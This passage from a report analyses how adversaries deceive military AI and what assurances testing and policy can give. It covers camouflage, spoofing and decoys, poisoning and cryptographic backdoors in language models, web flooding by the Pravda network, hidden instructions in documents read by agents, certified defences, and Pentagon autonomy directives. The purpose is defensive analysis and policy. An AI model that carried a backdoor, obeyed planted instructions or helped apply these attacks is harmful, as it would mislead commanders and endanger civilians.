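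Failed attempts are also risky for the enemy, because someone may notice them. Suppose an enemy plants documents one at a time, and each has a 1% chance of working and a 5% chance of alerting the staff. The chance that one works before the staff notice is 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. If the staff notice only one document in 1,000, that chance rises to about 91%. An army that cannot make its model more resistant could still gain a lot by getting better at noticing failed attempts.

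The enemy chooses what to instruct the system to do, so the average harm from ordinary errors is a poor guide to the harm from successful attacks. Some successful attacks would do little harm, such as one that only removes an irrelevant paragraph from a summary.

### Poisoning with 250 documents

Researchers generally assumed that to poison a language model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training text, such as 0.1%. Larger models therefore seemed harder to poison, because they train on more text. At that share, poisoning a model with 13 billion adjustable numbers would take about 155,000 documents of the length used in a 2025 experiment that tested the assumption.

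In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a language model to produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, each with between 600 million and 13 billion adjustable numbers, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text.

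The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but it did not work with 100. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents were still enough, even though they made up only 0.00016% of those models' training text. The models wrote normally when the phrase was absent.

In two further experiments, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share. In one, the phrase made a model switch from English to German. In the other, it made a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. A similar but different phrase usually had no effect in either case, so testers who guessed almost the right phrase would usually have seen normal behavior.

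These results are strong for the behaviours the team studied, but it is less clear how far they carry over to war. The best current models probably have far more than 13 billion parameters, and teaching a model to produce gibberish is simple and the result is easy to notice. An enemy would prefer a model that quietly left one unit out of its summaries. The experiment with harmful requests came closer to this, but the poison was in the small, selected set of examples used in the last stage of training. An outsider would find it much harder to add text to such a set than to the public web, unless it had someone inside the contractor that prepares the set.

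More training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. An army that trains a commercial model further on its own reports might therefore weaken a backdoor without knowing it was there. But it could not count on this. Backdoors that had all worked almost perfectly at first faded at different speeds, and Souly and colleagues could not explain why.

### Triggers that no test can find

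A fixed phrase is a fairly crude trigger. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that someone who trains a model for a customer can hide a trigger much better with a digital signature. A signature is a string of digits that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message, but that anyone can check.

A backdoored model can be built to treat a small part of each input as a digital signature on the rest. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer the attacker wants. Otherwise, it gives the same answer as the model without the backdoor. In a photograph, the attacker could hide the signature in changes too slight for a person to see. A tester without the signing key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two models give different answers.

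At a common security level, a random guess at a signature succeeds with a probability of about 3 × 10^−39. If the truck recogniser had such a backdoor, the chance of finding it in 10,000 random trials would be about 3 × 10^−35. No red team, however skilled, would do better if it could only feed in pictures and look at the answers.

A tester who can look inside the model might notice the part that checks signatures, so Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction for certain simple learning methods that rely on random numbers. The dishonest trainer tampers with those numbers, and the finished model looks like an honestly trained one even to someone who has all its settings and all the training data. They did not prove this for large language models or for the image networks in most recognisers.

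Both results depend on unproved assumptions. The first needs a secure signature scheme. Nobody has proved that one exists, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP, an open question in computer science. Breaking one scheme would not refute the result, since the attacker could use another, and a faster way of solving the underlying problems might only force the attacker to use longer keys. The second assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve. Cryptographers still rely on such assumptions, so a certifying authority has no good reason to expect them to fail.

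Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker cannot get the same protection just by poisoning labelled examples. The model has to learn the rule for recognising a trigger from those examples, so a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, it is also too hard for the model, and the backdoor does not work.

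Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together when the secret was simple, but both stayed at chance when the secret made the rule as hard to learn as a lattice problem.

Kaneko's proof does not contradict Goldwasser and colleagues, because their attacker controls more than the labels. That attacker plants a backdoor through the random numbers used in training or by changing the model's settings directly. A dishonest contractor could do this, but an enemy that can only post documents on the web seems unable to. Kaneko's proof leaves open a case between these two, in which an enemy supplies training examples designed around a secret key.

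Kaneko's result also helps a defender less before a war than after an attack. The defender needs examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, and Kaneko leaves open where these come from. If the enemy has never used its trigger, the defender may have none. Reconstructing the rule is also a different task from detecting a backdoor, so an authority cannot use this proof to declare a model clean.

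Knowing who trained the truck recogniser may therefore matter more than testing it on another 10,000 pictures. Records of who trained the model, on what data and on whose computers provide evidence about a hidden backdoor, while test results provide almost none in the case that Goldwasser and colleagues describe.

### The Pravda network

Russia may already be trying to influence civilian chatbots by flooding the web with text. The Pravda network, a group of around 150 websites, republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin social media posts in dozens of languages. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspected that they were aimed at software that collects text for AI systems.

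NewsGuard, an American company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that this was working. It asked ten leading chatbots about false claims the network had spread, and they repeated the claims in about 33% of answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disagreed in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They tested four chatbots and found false claims in 5% of answers and references to Pravda sites in 8%. Most of the references appeared in answers to narrow questions on which reliable sources had published little.

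The two studies measured different things, so both sets of figures may be right. NewsGuard built its prompts around the network's own claims and wrote some of them as a person spreading disinformation would. That is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary users encounter the claims. The second study better explains when the sites appear. Neither shows that Russia changed what the models learned in training, because a chatbot that searches the web can quote a page that wasn't in its training data. Both studies also tested chatbots that are now old.

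The experiment with 250 documents does not answer this question either, because it trained models to react to a rare phrase that was not discussed elsewhere in the training text. Training text would contain many true reports of a well-known event, so 250 copies of a false claim about it might have no effect.

These studies concern public chatbots, and there is no public evidence that the Pravda sites have misled a military system. But military questions are often narrow. If a commander asks who held a certain village last night, the system may have only a few reports to search, and the enemy may have written most of them.

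## What can be promised about inputs nobody has tested?

Testers will never see most of what an enemy paints, transmits or writes, but an authority can still make some promises about how the system will handle it. It can prove that small changes to a picture will not alter the model's answer. It can also check where a signal or document came from, limit what the system may do regardless of its inputs, or promise to repair the system quickly after someone has fooled it.

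### A proof about small changes

Randomised smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee for an image model of any design. The defender makes thousands of copies of a picture, adds random noise to each, has the model label them all, and takes the most common label as the answer. If an enemy slightly alters the original picture, every noisy copy shifts by the same small amount. The noise largely drowns out the shift, so most labels stay the same.

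The size of shift that the vote will survive follows from a formula that Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, state it as

radius = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and p_a and p_b are the shares of noisy copies that get the most common label and the second most common. Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The radius measures the total change to the picture, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each number in it.

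Suppose the truck recogniser uses noise with σ = 0.5 and labels 90% of the noisy copies "truck" and 10% "no truck". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28, so the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. No change smaller than that can overturn the vote, however the enemy designs it, because even a change of exactly 0.64 could at worst cut the share of "truck" votes from 90% to 50%.

The shares are estimates from a sample. Hedayatnia and colleagues use 10,000 noisy copies of each picture and accept a 0.1% risk of overstating the radius. The reasoning is the same as for the truck recogniser's 10,000 clean trials, but here it holds against an enemy, because the defender draws the noise and the enemy cannot influence it. The sample size also limits the radius the defender can claim. Even if all 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can conclude only that at least 99.93% of all possible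 copies would, which limits the radius to about 3.2 with σ = 1.

Hedayatnia and colleagues measured how many pictures they could both label correctly and certify at various radii. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The last column of the table expresses each radius in terms of repainted pixels. On the usual scale, each of a pixel's three colour values runs from 0 to 1, so turning one pixel from black to white changes the picture by √3, or about 1.73.

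| Radius | Pictures certified | Ordinary accuracy of the same model | Pixels an enemy could turn from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 74% | 79% | None |
| 1.0 | 64% | 79% | None |
| 1.5 | 56% | 79% | None |
| 2.0 | 40% | 68% | One |
| 2.5 | 38% | 68% | Two |
| 3.0 | 29% | 68% | Three |

These figures come from only 100 pictures, so each could be off by nine or ten points. The larger radii need stronger noise, which is why ordinary accuracy falls from 79% to 68%.

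Repainting a truck changes its image by far more than any of these radii. If the truck fills 50 by 50 pixels and white stripes brighten half of them by 0.7 in each colour, the total change is about 43, or 14 times the largest radius in the table. The model may still recognise the truck, but the proof gives no reason to expect it.

The amount of computing required is also a problem for a small drone. Certifying every frame of a video at 30 frames a second, with 10,000 noisy copies of each, would take 300,000 runs of the model per second. Before the model labels each copy, a second, larger network has to remove the noise. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) reports a method that runs 9 to 12 times faster than the best pipelines of this kind, although those pipelines still certify more ImageNet pictures.

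*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaces the random noise with a network whose scores cannot change faster than the picture does, so a clear enough lead for one label guarantees that label for all nearby pictures. The design was scaled up to between one and two billion adjustable numbers and certified up to 8% more at radius 1 than earlier networks of its type. Both lines of work reduce the computation needed for the guarantee or widen it somewhat, but both remain far from covering a change as large as repainting a truck.

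### A proof about patches

Certified patch defences are designed for a much stronger attack on a small part of the picture, in which the enemy may change the pixels inside one rectangle in any way but none outside it. PatchCleanser, one of the best-known of these defences, covers parts of the picture with blank masks, placed so that at least one mask completely hides the patch, wherever it is.

Suppose the model labels a clean picture correctly under every possible pair of masks, and an enemy then adds a patch. If the first mask hides the patch, the model gives the right label wherever the second mask goes. A wrong label cannot stay the same under every second mask, because one of those masks will hide the patch and the model will then give the right label. The defence therefore returns the label that stays the same under every second mask.

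Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) report in *CertMask* that PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of ImageNet pictures against a square patch covering 2% of the picture. Their own defence, CertMask, certifies 75.5% and needs only one round of masks.

The higher figure needs some caution because the published voting rule seems to have a gap. In the main experiments, exactly six masks hide any given patch. When the labels disagree, CertMask returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. An enemy could design a patch that also produces the right label under one mask that doesn't hide it. The right label would then appear seven times, so the rule would miss it and could return the enemy's label as the majority. Until someone closes this gap, PatchCleanser's figure is safer to rely on.

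PatchCleanser's proof covers a clean picture to which somebody might later add a patch, but a truck in a drone's view may already carry one. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, proved that the usual masking defences can never certify a picture once a patch on it has fooled the underlying model. They attacked 500 ImageNet pictures with patches covering about 2% of each picture, and the undefended model got every one wrong. PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, still labelled 62.2% correctly but could not certify any of those answers. Their own defence, MRCert, labelled only 49.0% correctly but certified 24.8%. An army might reasonably prefer MRCert's result for a weapon, since the army could let the weapon act only on certified answers.

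All these defences assume that the defender knows how large the patch can be, and they weaken quickly as it grows or as the enemy adds another. Neither PatchCURE nor a rival defence could certify any picture against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which together cover less than a tenth of the picture. No masking defence can handle a truck painted all over, however good the model becomes, because a mask that hides all the paint also hides the truck.

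These proofs also apply to models that give one label to a whole picture, while a drone has to find vehicles in a scene. For that task, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) tested defences that come without a proof, using a printed patch and 540 frames from a phone camera. Two, LGS and NAPGuard, effectively removed the patch. A third, PAD, had done well on stored pictures but did worse in this test because it tended to mistake people for patches, a fault that could cause a weapon to overlook people it should avoid.

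### What GARD produced

DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) programme was meant to find theoretical foundations and defences that work against broad categories of attack. In its budget documents, DARPA called existing defences brittle because researchers had designed them against individual attacks. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the programme's final budget request was $10 million for fiscal 2024, when it was due to wind down. Matt Turek, a senior DARPA official, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both noise patterns and physical tricks, and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's AI office.

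DARPA's web page *GARD* lists the programme's four public products. Armory is a testbed where researchers can compare defences under the same conditions. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox contains ready-made attacks and defences. IBM started the toolbox, and GARD's manager, Bruce Draper, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that the programme "made it better". APRICOT is a dataset for testing patch attacks in the physical world. The fourth product is a set of practice models, supplied by Google, for people learning to evaluate defences.

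These products help testers avoid the weak evaluations that misled many inventors of defences, but none guarantees anything about a fielded weapon. DARPA may have passed stronger results to the military in private, but it still saw a need to start SABER soon afterwards.

### Checks on where an input came from

A system can reject inputs whose origin it cannot verify. Galileo, the European satellite navigation system, has offered civilian users such a check since 2025. Each satellite sends its message with a short code computed from a secret key, and reveals the key a little later. The receiver uses the key to confirm the code. An enemy cannot compute a valid code before the key is public, and a receiver with a roughly correct clock will reject any code that arrives afterwards. American military receivers can use encrypted signals, which are also hard for an enemy to imitate.

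Such a check proves who wrote the message, but a receiver calculates its position from when the message arrives. Radio waves travel about 300 metres in a microsecond. If an enemy records a genuine signal and rebroadcasts it ten microseconds late, the satellite seems three kilometres farther away, although every digit of the message is authentic. An enemy who rebroadcasts the signals of all the satellites together can make the receiver report the position of the enemy's antenna. A good receiver may detect a sudden jump in time or signal strength, or that all the signals come from one direction. The enemy can also jam the real signal, which leaves the drone with no satellite position despite the check.

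Comparing data from several sensors makes deception harder, because paint that confuses an ordinary camera may not affect a thermal one. The drone in DARPA's SABER programme carries both kinds of camera, and the ground vehicle carries cameras and a laser scanner. DARPA therefore tells its red team to consider effects on more than one sensor.

How much protection this gives depends on the rule for combining the sensors. Suppose an enemy's countermeasures make each of two cameras miss 10% of trucks, independently of each other. Software that marks a truck when either camera detects one will miss 1% of trucks, while software that requires both cameras to agree will miss 19%. But a decoy has to fool only one camera under the first rule, and both under the second. An army that requires both cameras to agree so that it strikes fewer buses by mistake therefore also makes trucks easier to hide.

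The enemy can also make the cameras' failures no longer independent. A single insulating cover may hide both a truck's shape and its heat, so that the cameras fail together. The miss rate under either rule would then be about 10%, and could be much higher if the cover works well.

For documents, an army can require a digital signature that shows which patrol's device produced a report and that nobody has altered it since. An enemy would then have to capture a device or steal its key to get a forged patrol report into the database. But intelligence staffs also collect intercepted messages, captured papers and foreign websites because the enemy wrote them. A record of origin lets the system treat such text as less trustworthy, but it cannot establish that the text is true or free of hidden instructions.

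A decoy passes every check of this kind. Suppose a drone photographs a dummy rocket launcher with a heater inside. The navigation signal is genuine, the two cameras agree, and the drone signs the picture before sending it. All the records are authentic because the sensors accurately recorded an object that the enemy built for them to detect.

### Limits that hold whatever the system sees

The firmest promises do not depend on the input. One precedent is a 1996 protocol to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons, which covers anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10% of them may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. Manufacturers can check both limits with ordinary tests. If 3,000 tested mines all stop working within 120 days, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that no more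 than one in 1,000 would still work after that time. The result carries over to war because an enemy has little influence on a mine's timer or battery.

An AI weapon can have similar limits. If a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its battery lasts 30 minutes, it cannot hit anything more than 50 kilometres from its launch point, even if its recogniser mistakes every object for a truck. An army could also load one warhead per drone and start a timer that disables the drone, which would let the army promise an upper limit on the number of strikes and how long they can continue.

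Software can draw a tighter boundary, such as a ten-kilometre stretch of road, but it relies on an estimate of the drone's position. A false satellite signal that shifts this estimate by several kilometres shifts the boundary by the same distance. The boundary then depends on an enemy-made input, so the drone needs a second source of position data that the enemy would have to falsify separately.

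Within the permitted area and time, the enemy can still hide trucks or draw a strike onto a bus. The value of limiting area and time therefore depends on whether civilians are present. On a road that civilians use every day, the limit caps the number of possible victims but doesn't protect any particular one. Over open sea with no civilian shipping, or along a trench line that civilians left long ago, it may be the best safeguard available.

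Another limit is to make a weapon stop when its software has low confidence in its answer. Randomised smoothing includes such a rule and returns no answer if the vote among the noisy copies is too close. For a drone looking for trucks, doing nothing is usually the safer mistake, but the enemy can exploit the rule by painting a truck to lower the software's confidence. In missile defence, doing nothing is dangerous, since a ship that holds its fire because of an unclear radar track may be hit. The rule also fails when a model gives a wrong label with high confidence, as learned models often do.

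For language models, the equivalent limit is to withhold tools. If an agent that reads captured documents cannot send orders, delete files or contact other systems, a hidden instruction cannot make it do so. A program outside the model has to enforce this, because the enemy's text could override an instruction telling the agent not to use a tool. Rules of this kind have held up better against adaptive attackers than filters have.

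An enemy can still corrupt what the agent is allowed to produce. An agent that only writes summaries can write a misleading one, and a commander or another agent with more tools may act on it. The limit therefore has to apply wherever the agent's output is used. If the second agent can issue orders, an army that wants to keep its promise has to treat the first agent's summary as enemy-made input too.

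### When a person approves each strike

Human approval works well against tricks that fool only software, such as stripes on a truck or an odd sticker on a bus, but much less well if the operator has the same false information as the software.

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no signal identifying it as friendly. The operators had about a minute to decide and could see only the symbol that the software had assigned to the aircraft. Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed an American navy pilot in a similar mistake. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later noted that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had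 trained its operators to trust the software.

No enemy caused these errors, and trained operators still approved them or let them happen. An enemy who could create the same kind of false track on purpose would have good reason to, especially during a missile attack, when operators have the least time to question it.

Laboratory evidence supports this. In 1999, the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some had a computer that alerted them to problems and was usually right. When the computer gave no alert, these students missed problems far more often than students who had no computer. Many also followed the computer's wrong advice when other instruments they knew to be reliable contradicted it. The study tested students rather than soldiers, but the Patriot crews suggest that military training does not remove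 the problem and may even add to it.

The value of human approval therefore depends mostly on what else the operator can see. Suppose a trick makes the software propose a wrong target 100 times. An operator with a separate source of information, and the time to use it, might approve ten of those strikes, while one who sees only the software's symbol might approve 90. In both cases, the state could truthfully certify that a person approves every strike.

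An enemy can also choose tricks that work on people. In June 2026, after the first striped trucks appeared, the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reported that Russia was using more civilian-looking vehicles to carry supplies through occupied territory. *Russian Forces Disguise Military Vehicles as Civilian Trucks Near Crimea Supply Routes* (Litnarovych, 2026) cites an agent of Atesh, a partisan movement opposed to the Russian occupation. Both sources support Ukraine, but the tactic makes sense for an army whose trucks are under constant attack.

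A person watching the video would struggle with such a truck much as the software does. Checking the source of the picture or comparing it with a thermal image would not help much, since civilian trucks have warm engines too. The operator can either let the truck pass, in which case the disguise has worked, or approve the strike and risk killing a civilian driver. Other intelligence, such as a report from someone who watched soldiers load the truck, could settle the question, but it will rarely arrive in time.

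Approval also needs a working link between the drone and its operator. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University told France 24 that jamming had pushed developers towards drones that need no link. She said it had also led Ukraine to guide some small drones through fibre-optic cables, which an enemy cannot jam by radio. A cable lets the operator keep control where a radio drone would have to act on its own, but the truck on the camera may still be a dummy.

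### Repairing the system after someone fools it

An army that cannot prevent a trick can promise to repair its system quickly. For the striped trucks, this would mean retraining the system on thousands of new pictures, as Humphreys described. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, Russian forces are constantly testing new camouflage, and Ukrainian forces say they keep adapting to it.

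The value of such a promise depends on the speed of both sides. Suppose the enemy introduces a new pattern every 30 days, and the defender needs 14 days to notice it, collect and label pictures, retrain, test and update its drones. The drones are then vulnerable for 14 of every 30 days, or 47% of the time. If the enemy can change its paint every ten days, the repair always comes too late. The experts Chapple interviewed expected any vivid pattern to have a short life, but that helps the defender only if the enemy takes longer to produce the next pattern than the defender takes to make the repair.

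Engineers could shorten the delay with synthetic pictures, since they can paint stripes onto stored photographs within hours. Noticing the problem may take longer, because someone has to learn about the missed trucks from other footage or from the supplies that got through.

Retraining can also cause new mistakes. Branka Marijan warned in the same France 24 article that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern might flag harmless things that resemble it, such as a company logo on a civilian lorry or a design on a wall. Even a small increase in such errors can matter because civilian vehicles usually outnumber military ones. A road might, for example, carry 20 striped army trucks and 10,000 civilian vehicles a day.

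| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Striped trucks marked | 20%, or 4 a day | 90%, or 18 a day |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 1 in 10,000, or 1 a day | 1 in 1,000, or 10 a day |
| Share of all marks that are civilian | 20% | 36% |

A quick test that used only pictures of striped trucks would look like a great success, because it would cover only the first of the three rows.

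No public measurement of this effect exists for the drones in Ukraine, but *ARMOR* (2026) measured a different side effect in a program that finds cars from above. With printed patches on the cars' roofs, the program's average confidence that a car was present fell to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Special training raised it to 0.75. But in blurred footage of cars without patches, the specially trained version's confidence was only 0.65, compared with 0.92 for the version without a defence. Blur is common in video from a moving drone, so an army that used this training could miss some ordinary trucks that it used to find.

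### What an update does to the old evidence

Strictly speaking, the truck recogniser's 10,000 trials without a failure apply only to the version tested. If the army needs an update within days, it may have time for only 300 new trials. Even if all 300 succeed, they support an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate, compared with 0.03% for the original version.

Engineers can carry over some of the old evidence by comparing the two versions. Whenever the new version fails on a scene, either the old version fails on it too or the two versions give different answers. It follows that, for any one distribution of scenes,

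failure rate of the new version ≤ failure rate of the old version + rate at which the two disagree

Measuring disagreement takes little work, because nobody has to label the pictures. If the versions agree on all 3,000 randomly drawn scenes, the rate of disagreement is probably at most 0.001. The bound for the new version is then 0.0013, about four times the old one but still useful. This comparison is a good way to check that an urgent update has not damaged the system's ordinary performance.

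Comparing the old and new versions does not help with inputs that an enemy chooses. The engineers want the versions to disagree on striped trucks, so those scenes need fresh trials with correct labels. A red team that could not fool the old version has learned little about the new one, because two models can agree on nearly every ordinary picture and still have different weak points.

A mathematical guarantee also applies only to the trained version of the model it was computed for. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a model that recognises traffic signs and could certify only 4.8% of the pictures. After the researchers trained the model on partly masked pictures, the same defence certified 60.0%. An urgent update trained without masked pictures might therefore lose most of the guarantee, even if ordinary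 accuracy hardly changed. However, engineers can recompute a proof faster than an army can repeat field trials. Zhou and colleagues needed 34 hours on one graphics card to run MRCert's certification on ImageNet's whole validation set.

Every update also gives the enemy a new version to study, and the enemy may have influenced its training. The pictures used for a battlefield repair mostly show vehicles that the enemy painted and parked where drones would film them. If Russia learned that Ukraine was training drones to look for stripes, it could paint stripes on wrecks and dummies to attract strikes, and send its working trucks out in plain green. It could also put a small extra mark on some objects in the hope that the new model would learn to rely on it. Engineers who know about this risk can check for it and mix in older pictures, but doing so slows a repair that was promised to be fast.

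## What do national rules require to be shown about enemy action?

Since 2023, the Pentagon has required testers to show, before an autonomous weapon is approved for service, that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct faults that appear in use. The requirement is part of Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on weapons that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive also contains one of the few public standards for how such weapons must perform against an enemy, and the Pentagon weakened that standard when it revised the directive in 2023.

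### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the original 2012 policy of the same name. The two versions differ on enemy action in five places.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What testing and training achieve | They "will ensure" that the weapon works as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
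| The enemy it must work against | "adaptive adversaries" | "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Repair | No requirement | Testers must show that the weapon can be reprogrammed quickly |
| New enemy countermeasures | Not listed as a reason for a new review | Can require a new senior review |
| Waiver in urgent need | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception in the waiver clause |

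Testing cannot ensure that a weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. Officials who took the 2012 wording literally could never have approved a weapon, so in practice they must have accepted less than it required. The Pentagon changed the wording to "sufficient confidence" and so admitted that some doubt will remain when officials sign.

The directive did not specify how much doubt is acceptable. The truck recogniser's clean trials give a figure for the doubt in scenes like those in the test, but no similar figure exists for scenes that an enemy arranges, so testers have to judge what is "sufficient". The directive sensibly links the standard of testing to the harm that a mistaken attack could do. A drone that will fly over a city should need stronger evidence than one that will fly over empty sea, but the link to harm does not help testers obtain that evidence.

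The words "realistic and practicable" also allow for the fact that no weapon can work against every possible countermeasure. This is also reasonable, since otherwise a critic could block any weapon by imagining an opponent with unlimited skill and a copy of the software. The drawback is that someone on the weapon's own side has to decide in advance which countermeasures the enemy will find practicable.

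The testing section of the 2023 directive keeps the stronger wording. The tests are still meant to "ensure" that weapons function against adaptive adversaries, and the section omits the two new adjectives. The weaker wording probably governs, because it sets the policy that the testing section carries out.

In its 2023 revision, the Pentagon replaced a requirement on enemy action that it could not meet with one that is hard to verify. Most commentators thought the revision changed little, which seems right about the approval process. *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (Kahn, 2023) described it as adding clarity rather than making substantial changes, and Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits on developing such weapons.

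### Who decides what is realistic

The directive's glossary defines neither "realistic" nor "practicable". The military service that wants the weapon designs it and runs most of the tests. For major programmes, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the operational test plan and judges whether the results, including those for "potential adversary action", give sufficient confidence. The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must then approve the weapon before it enters service. The working group that supports these officials consists entirely of government employees and serving military personnel.

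These people can make good decisions about known methods. An official who had read the RAND study could reasonably leave printed patterns out of the tests for an aircraft that films from many kilometres away, and require static and radar reflectors instead. They are less able to judge methods that nobody has used yet. In early 1943, a German panel might have called foil strips practicable, since German engineers had tried them, but its intelligence files would not have included the enemy's plan to drop them over Hamburg.

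The checklist for the three officials is also weaker than the general policy. They must verify that the tests "assess" performance under realistic conditions, including possible enemy actions. On its own, this wording would allow a weapon that testers assessed and found easy to deceive. By contrast, the tests must "have demonstrated" success at quick reprogramming.

The directive also limits which failures must be minimised. Its definition of failure includes those caused by jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a recogniser that misses a striped truck has clearly failed. But the duty to minimise failures requires only reducing "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not mean to hit. The duty therefore applies in full when an enemy pattern makes the recogniser mark a bus as a truck. If stripes hide a real truck, the drone attacks nothing, and only the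 general requirement to function as anticipated applies.

Many systems are exempt from review by the three officials. One exemption covers semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. A second covers weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and the targets are objects rather than people. Decoys and false tracks have their clearest record of success against air defences, so the second exemption includes some of the weapons most exposed to deception. Exempt weapons must still meet the general standard on adaptive adversaries, but fewer people check whether they do.

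The directive applies only to weapons, so it may not cover software such as Agent Network that only proposes targets. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, finds it unclear where AI agents that propose courses of action would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring planted documents under the same standard as painted trucks, a large improvement for commanders who see only an agent's conclusions.

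The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review altogether in cases of urgent military need. Unlike the 2012 waiver clause, the 2023 clause does not protect the legal review, although a separate paragraph of the new directive still requires one. The Emerging Technology Observatory describes a legislative measure that would require the secretary to tell Congress about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason and expected duration. Urgent need is most likely to arise in war, so the senior review may be missing just when an enemy is trying hardest to deceive the weapon.

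Outsiders cannot see how officials have used this discretion. DefenseScoop (2023) found that the Pentagon repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through the review. The Pentagon has therefore not told the public which countermeasures it considers realistic.

### When the enemy changes its methods

Under the 2023 directive, an earlier approval does not cover a modified weapon if the expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside what officials approved. The modified weapon then needs two new reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding. The Pentagon thus recognises that evidence about one set of enemy methods may not apply to another.

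As written, however, the rule applies to modified weapons. Suppose Russia paints stripes on its trucks and an American drone starts to miss them. If engineers retrain the model, they may trigger a new senior review. If they leave it alone, nobody senior has to approve the drone again, even though the old approval was based on trucks without stripes. The military service must still monitor the surroundings in which it uses the weapon and arrange more tests when they change.

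A six-month review would also be too slow for the pace of change that the Azov officer described, because the approved version would always be out of date. Officials could avoid this by approving the drone for use against "visual camouflage" in general, which would include new paint. Engineers could then update the model in days, but the approval would cover patterns for which the testers have no evidence.

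Quick updates also need testing. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* explains that a system must be tested again after a change to its operating state, for instance through machine learning, to confirm that it is still safe and works as intended. Under the directive, automated tools are preferred for this testing where feasible. Such tools are better suited to checking ordinary performance than to checking how the system handles new paint patterns an enemy might use.

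### The 2026 review

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order is in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), whose main aim is to speed up the use of AI. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle. A yearly review is better than one every decade, but it is still slow compared with the pace of change in Ukraine.

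The memorandum sets a stricter requirement about enemies than either version of the directive. The armed forces and intelligence agencies must ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary possesses the capability to" disable or degrade an AI system on which American forces depend. Taken literally, this is impossible, because anyone with a jammer or white paint can degrade some drones. The memorandum suggests contract clauses, which cannot bind an enemy, as one way to comply, so its drafters were probably thinking mainly of suppliers that might switch off or alter their models.

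The White House also defines robustness as maintaining "a level of performance" in various circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This usefully stops a programme from calling a system robust merely because it works within its approved scope. But the definition sets no minimum level, so even a model that recognises only one striped truck in ten could meet it.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the defence secretary a week after the memorandum. He warned that foreign governments might deliberately trigger an incident with a hastily fielded weapon, because the United States could lose its bases or the right to fly over a country after a strike on allied soldiers or local civilians. He asked how the Pentagon would balance speed against enemy manipulation "designed specifically to cause friendly fire or civilian harm". DefenseScoop's *Senator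 questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that Gallego wanted answers by 26 June.

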